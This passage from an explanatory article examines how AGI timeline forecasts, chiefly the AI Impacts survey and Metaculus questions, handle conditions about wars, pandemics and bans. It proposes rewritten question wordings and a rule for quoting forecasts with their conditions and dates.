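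**The question should name the excluded events and the period.** For example, it could say, "Assume that before 2050 there is no war over Taiwan, no pandemic deadlier than COVID and no national ban on large training runs." Respondents then exclude the same events. But no list is complete, so the question also has to tell them to allow for everything not listed. The cut-off also creates a jump in the risk respondents have to consider, because someone whose 90% date is 2080 has to exclude a Taiwan war in 2049 but allow for one in 2051.

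**Question writers can state how a question resolves after each kind of disruption.** An example is "If a war or ban delays AGI, this question stays open and resolves to the eventual date." This works for forecasting platforms, but it makes the rules longer, and writers will still miss some cases.

Hardly anyone seems to publish both a conditional date and an all-things-considered one. The closest example from 2025 or 2026 is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, described earlier. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a date of 2050 if it arrives. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

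The institute doesn't give an overall median in its highlights, but readers can estimate one. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median is roughly 2058, eight years later than the date people are likely to quote.

### Conditional pairs

Metaculus also has a format for questions about specific derailments, called a conditional pair, in which forecasters give the probability of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. For example, they could give the chance of AGI before 2035 if China invades Taiwan before 2030, and the chance if it doesn't. Once it is clear whether China invaded, Metaculus annuls the half whose condition wasn't met and scores the other half as an ordinary question.

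Suppose forecasters give a 15% chance of an invasion, a 55% chance of AGI if there is an invasion and a 75% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of AGI is then 0.15 × 55% + 0.85 × 75%, or 72%. Readers get the forecast with and without an invasion, and anyone who disagrees with the 15% can substitute their own figure.

No such conditional pair on AGI and Taiwan seems to exist yet. A pair must combine two existing yes-or-no questions, and the main AGI question asks for a date, so someone would first have to write a version with a deadline. Metaculus also accepts individual questions from a group, so a group with deadlines in 2030, 2035 and 2040 could supply three pairs and give a rough curve of probability over time.

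The difference between 55% and 75% is not necessarily the effect of an invasion. If an AI race makes both AGI and war more likely, the difference will understate how much a war slows research. If AGI arrived in 2028 and China invaded in 2029, AGI's arrival would also count towards the invasion half, although the invasion came too late to affect it. Forecasters also have less incentive to think hard about the unlikely half, because if they put the chance of an invasion at 15%, they expect an 85% chance that Metaculus will annul their answer about it.

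### Two questions rewritten

A new version of the AI Impacts question could ask for two dates, one that leaves out a fixed list of events and one that takes everything into account:

> High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is possible once people know how to build machines that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. It doesn't matter whether anyone chooses to build or use the machines.
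>
> **Part A.** Imagine that none of these events can happen before HLMI is possible:
>
> - a war, pandemic or other disaster that kills more than 1% of the world's population within five years
> - a war that closes most of the world's advanced chip factories for more than a year
> - a law or treaty that stops large AI training runs in the United States or China for more than a year
>
> Assume everything else happens as you expect, including rivalry between countries, recessions, export controls, milder regulation, government crash programmes and AI systems that speed up research. In how many years would the chance that HLMI is possible reach 10%, 50% and 90%? Write "never" for any level it would not reach.
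>
> **Part B.** Answer the same question for the real world, where these events can happen.

The thresholds are arbitrary, but they are the same for everyone. Alice can tell from the mention of rivalry that she should keep the arms race in her forecast and remove only the war. The first paragraph also makes clear that the question is about feasibility.

Journalists can quote the Part B date without a condition. Researchers can use the Part A date, which assumes that none of the listed events happens. The difference between a respondent's two answers shows how much the possibility of those events changes that person's forecast.

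The main drawback is a longer survey. AI Impacts already limits length by sending most questions to only 5–50% of respondents. An extra part probably wouldn't put many people off, since on average 96% of those who saw a question in 2023 answered it. Even for the most-skipped question, about the number of years until AI could replace AI researchers, 90% answered.

For the AGI date question, the simplest approach is to ask for the real date and rule out annulment after a catastrophe:

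> **When will someone first announce a general AI system, counting all delays?** This question resolves to the date when someone first publicly describes a single AI system that can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions; average 90% on exam-style questions in many subjects; and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A demonstration or a credible statement by the developers is enough. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote, and Metaculus will replace anyone who can't serve. Forecasts should be for the actual date, allowing for wars, pandemics, bans, funding crashes, crash programmes and anything else that could change it. If an event delays AI research, the question stays open, and Metaculus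 will not annul it because of a catastrophe. If nobody has announced such a system by the end of 2199, the question resolves as later than 2199, whatever the reason. A secret system doesn't count until someone publicly describes it. If missing or conflicting evidence leaves it unclear whether a system passed the tests, the question resolves as Ambiguous. If humanity dies out, nobody will score this question, but forecasts should still allow for that risk.

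The last line is only a request, since the scoring system can't reward anyone for following it. The rule about replacements is needed because the question could stay open for more than 170 years. Metaculus already replaces unavailable members of its resolution councils, the panels it appoints to resolve some important questions.

Metaculus probably shouldn't replace the text of the existing question, on which about 1,900 people have forecast. Its policy is to consider whether a change would be unfair to them, and it is most willing to clarify questions that opened recently. It could add a note that catastrophes don't annul the question, because that is already the most natural reading of the criteria. The other changes would fit better in a new question.

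### A criticism of asking for dates at all

Rewording the AI Impacts survey's clauses would not answer every criticism of it. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the survey's "probabilistic, predictive and expert framing". They argue that this framing treats researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and reveals little about how uncertain they are or how much they disagree. Their own survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers asked mostly about attitudes and concerns.

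Questions that don't ask for probabilities still need a condition about disruption. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AGI is "inevitable", without defining AGI, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Someone who is sure that AGI is technically possible, but thinks a nuclear war might come first, could reasonably give any of those answers. A question that asks for a date without mentioning disruption is ambiguous in the same way.

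The AI Impacts survey could still benefit from their method, which was to ask researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, then sort about 3,700 answers into categories by hand. After the HLMI question, AI Impacts could ask, "Which events, if any, did you leave out of your forecast?" It already gives a random subset of respondents open-ended questions after some items. A few hundred answers would show what people take "major negative disruption" to mean, though somebody would have to read and sort them.

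In October 2025, Katja Grace of AI Impacts responded to an earlier release of the same survey. Grace mostly compared the two surveys' methods, but also defended asking for predictions. Grace argued that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future anyway, so it is better to have the guesses of many well-informed people than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace also conceded that experts' answers often change with the framing. Neither side discusses the disruption clause.

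Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had earlier objected to a different assumption. He told Scientific American that he declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading it, partly because some questions told respondents to assume HLMI would eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts. People can answer a hypothetical question without believing its premise, but if the premise puts sceptics off and they don't take part, the results will under-represent them. Adding a sentence such as "You can answer this even if you think HLMI will never exist" might help.

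### A rule for quoting

Anyone who quotes a forecast should state the condition, the event and when the forecasters answered. For the AI Impacts survey, that takes one sentence: "In October 2023, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, assuming no major setback to science." "Setback" summarizes the condition better than the abstract's "undisrupted", because the survey excludes only negative disruptions.

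A forecast needs to describe the event it predicts because the same label can refer to different things. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median HLMI date of 2030 among people who took its 2025 survey, 17 years earlier than AI Impacts' date. The two dates are not directly comparable because the AI Futures Project asked only about cognitive tasks, while AI Impacts asked about every task, including physical ones.

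The date of a forecast matters for platforms as well as surveys. The Metaculus median for AGI was April 2030 in early 2025, 2033 in February 2026 according to 80,000 Hours, and April 2030 again in December 2026. The text of the 80,000 Hours article gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, as of February 2026, while its summary table still has 2027, from January 2025.

In a table of forecasts, the condition can have its own column:

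| Source | When people answered | Event | Condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers | No major negative disruption to science | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) | 2050 |
| Metaculus | December 2026 | Someone announces a system that can pass four tests | None | 2030 |

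Headlines rarely have room for the "no major disruption" condition, the full definition and the year the forecast was made. "AI could match humans by 2047, researchers said in 2023" leaves out the condition and most of the definition, but readers can see how old the forecast is. The condition can then go in the first sentence of the article that mentions 2047.
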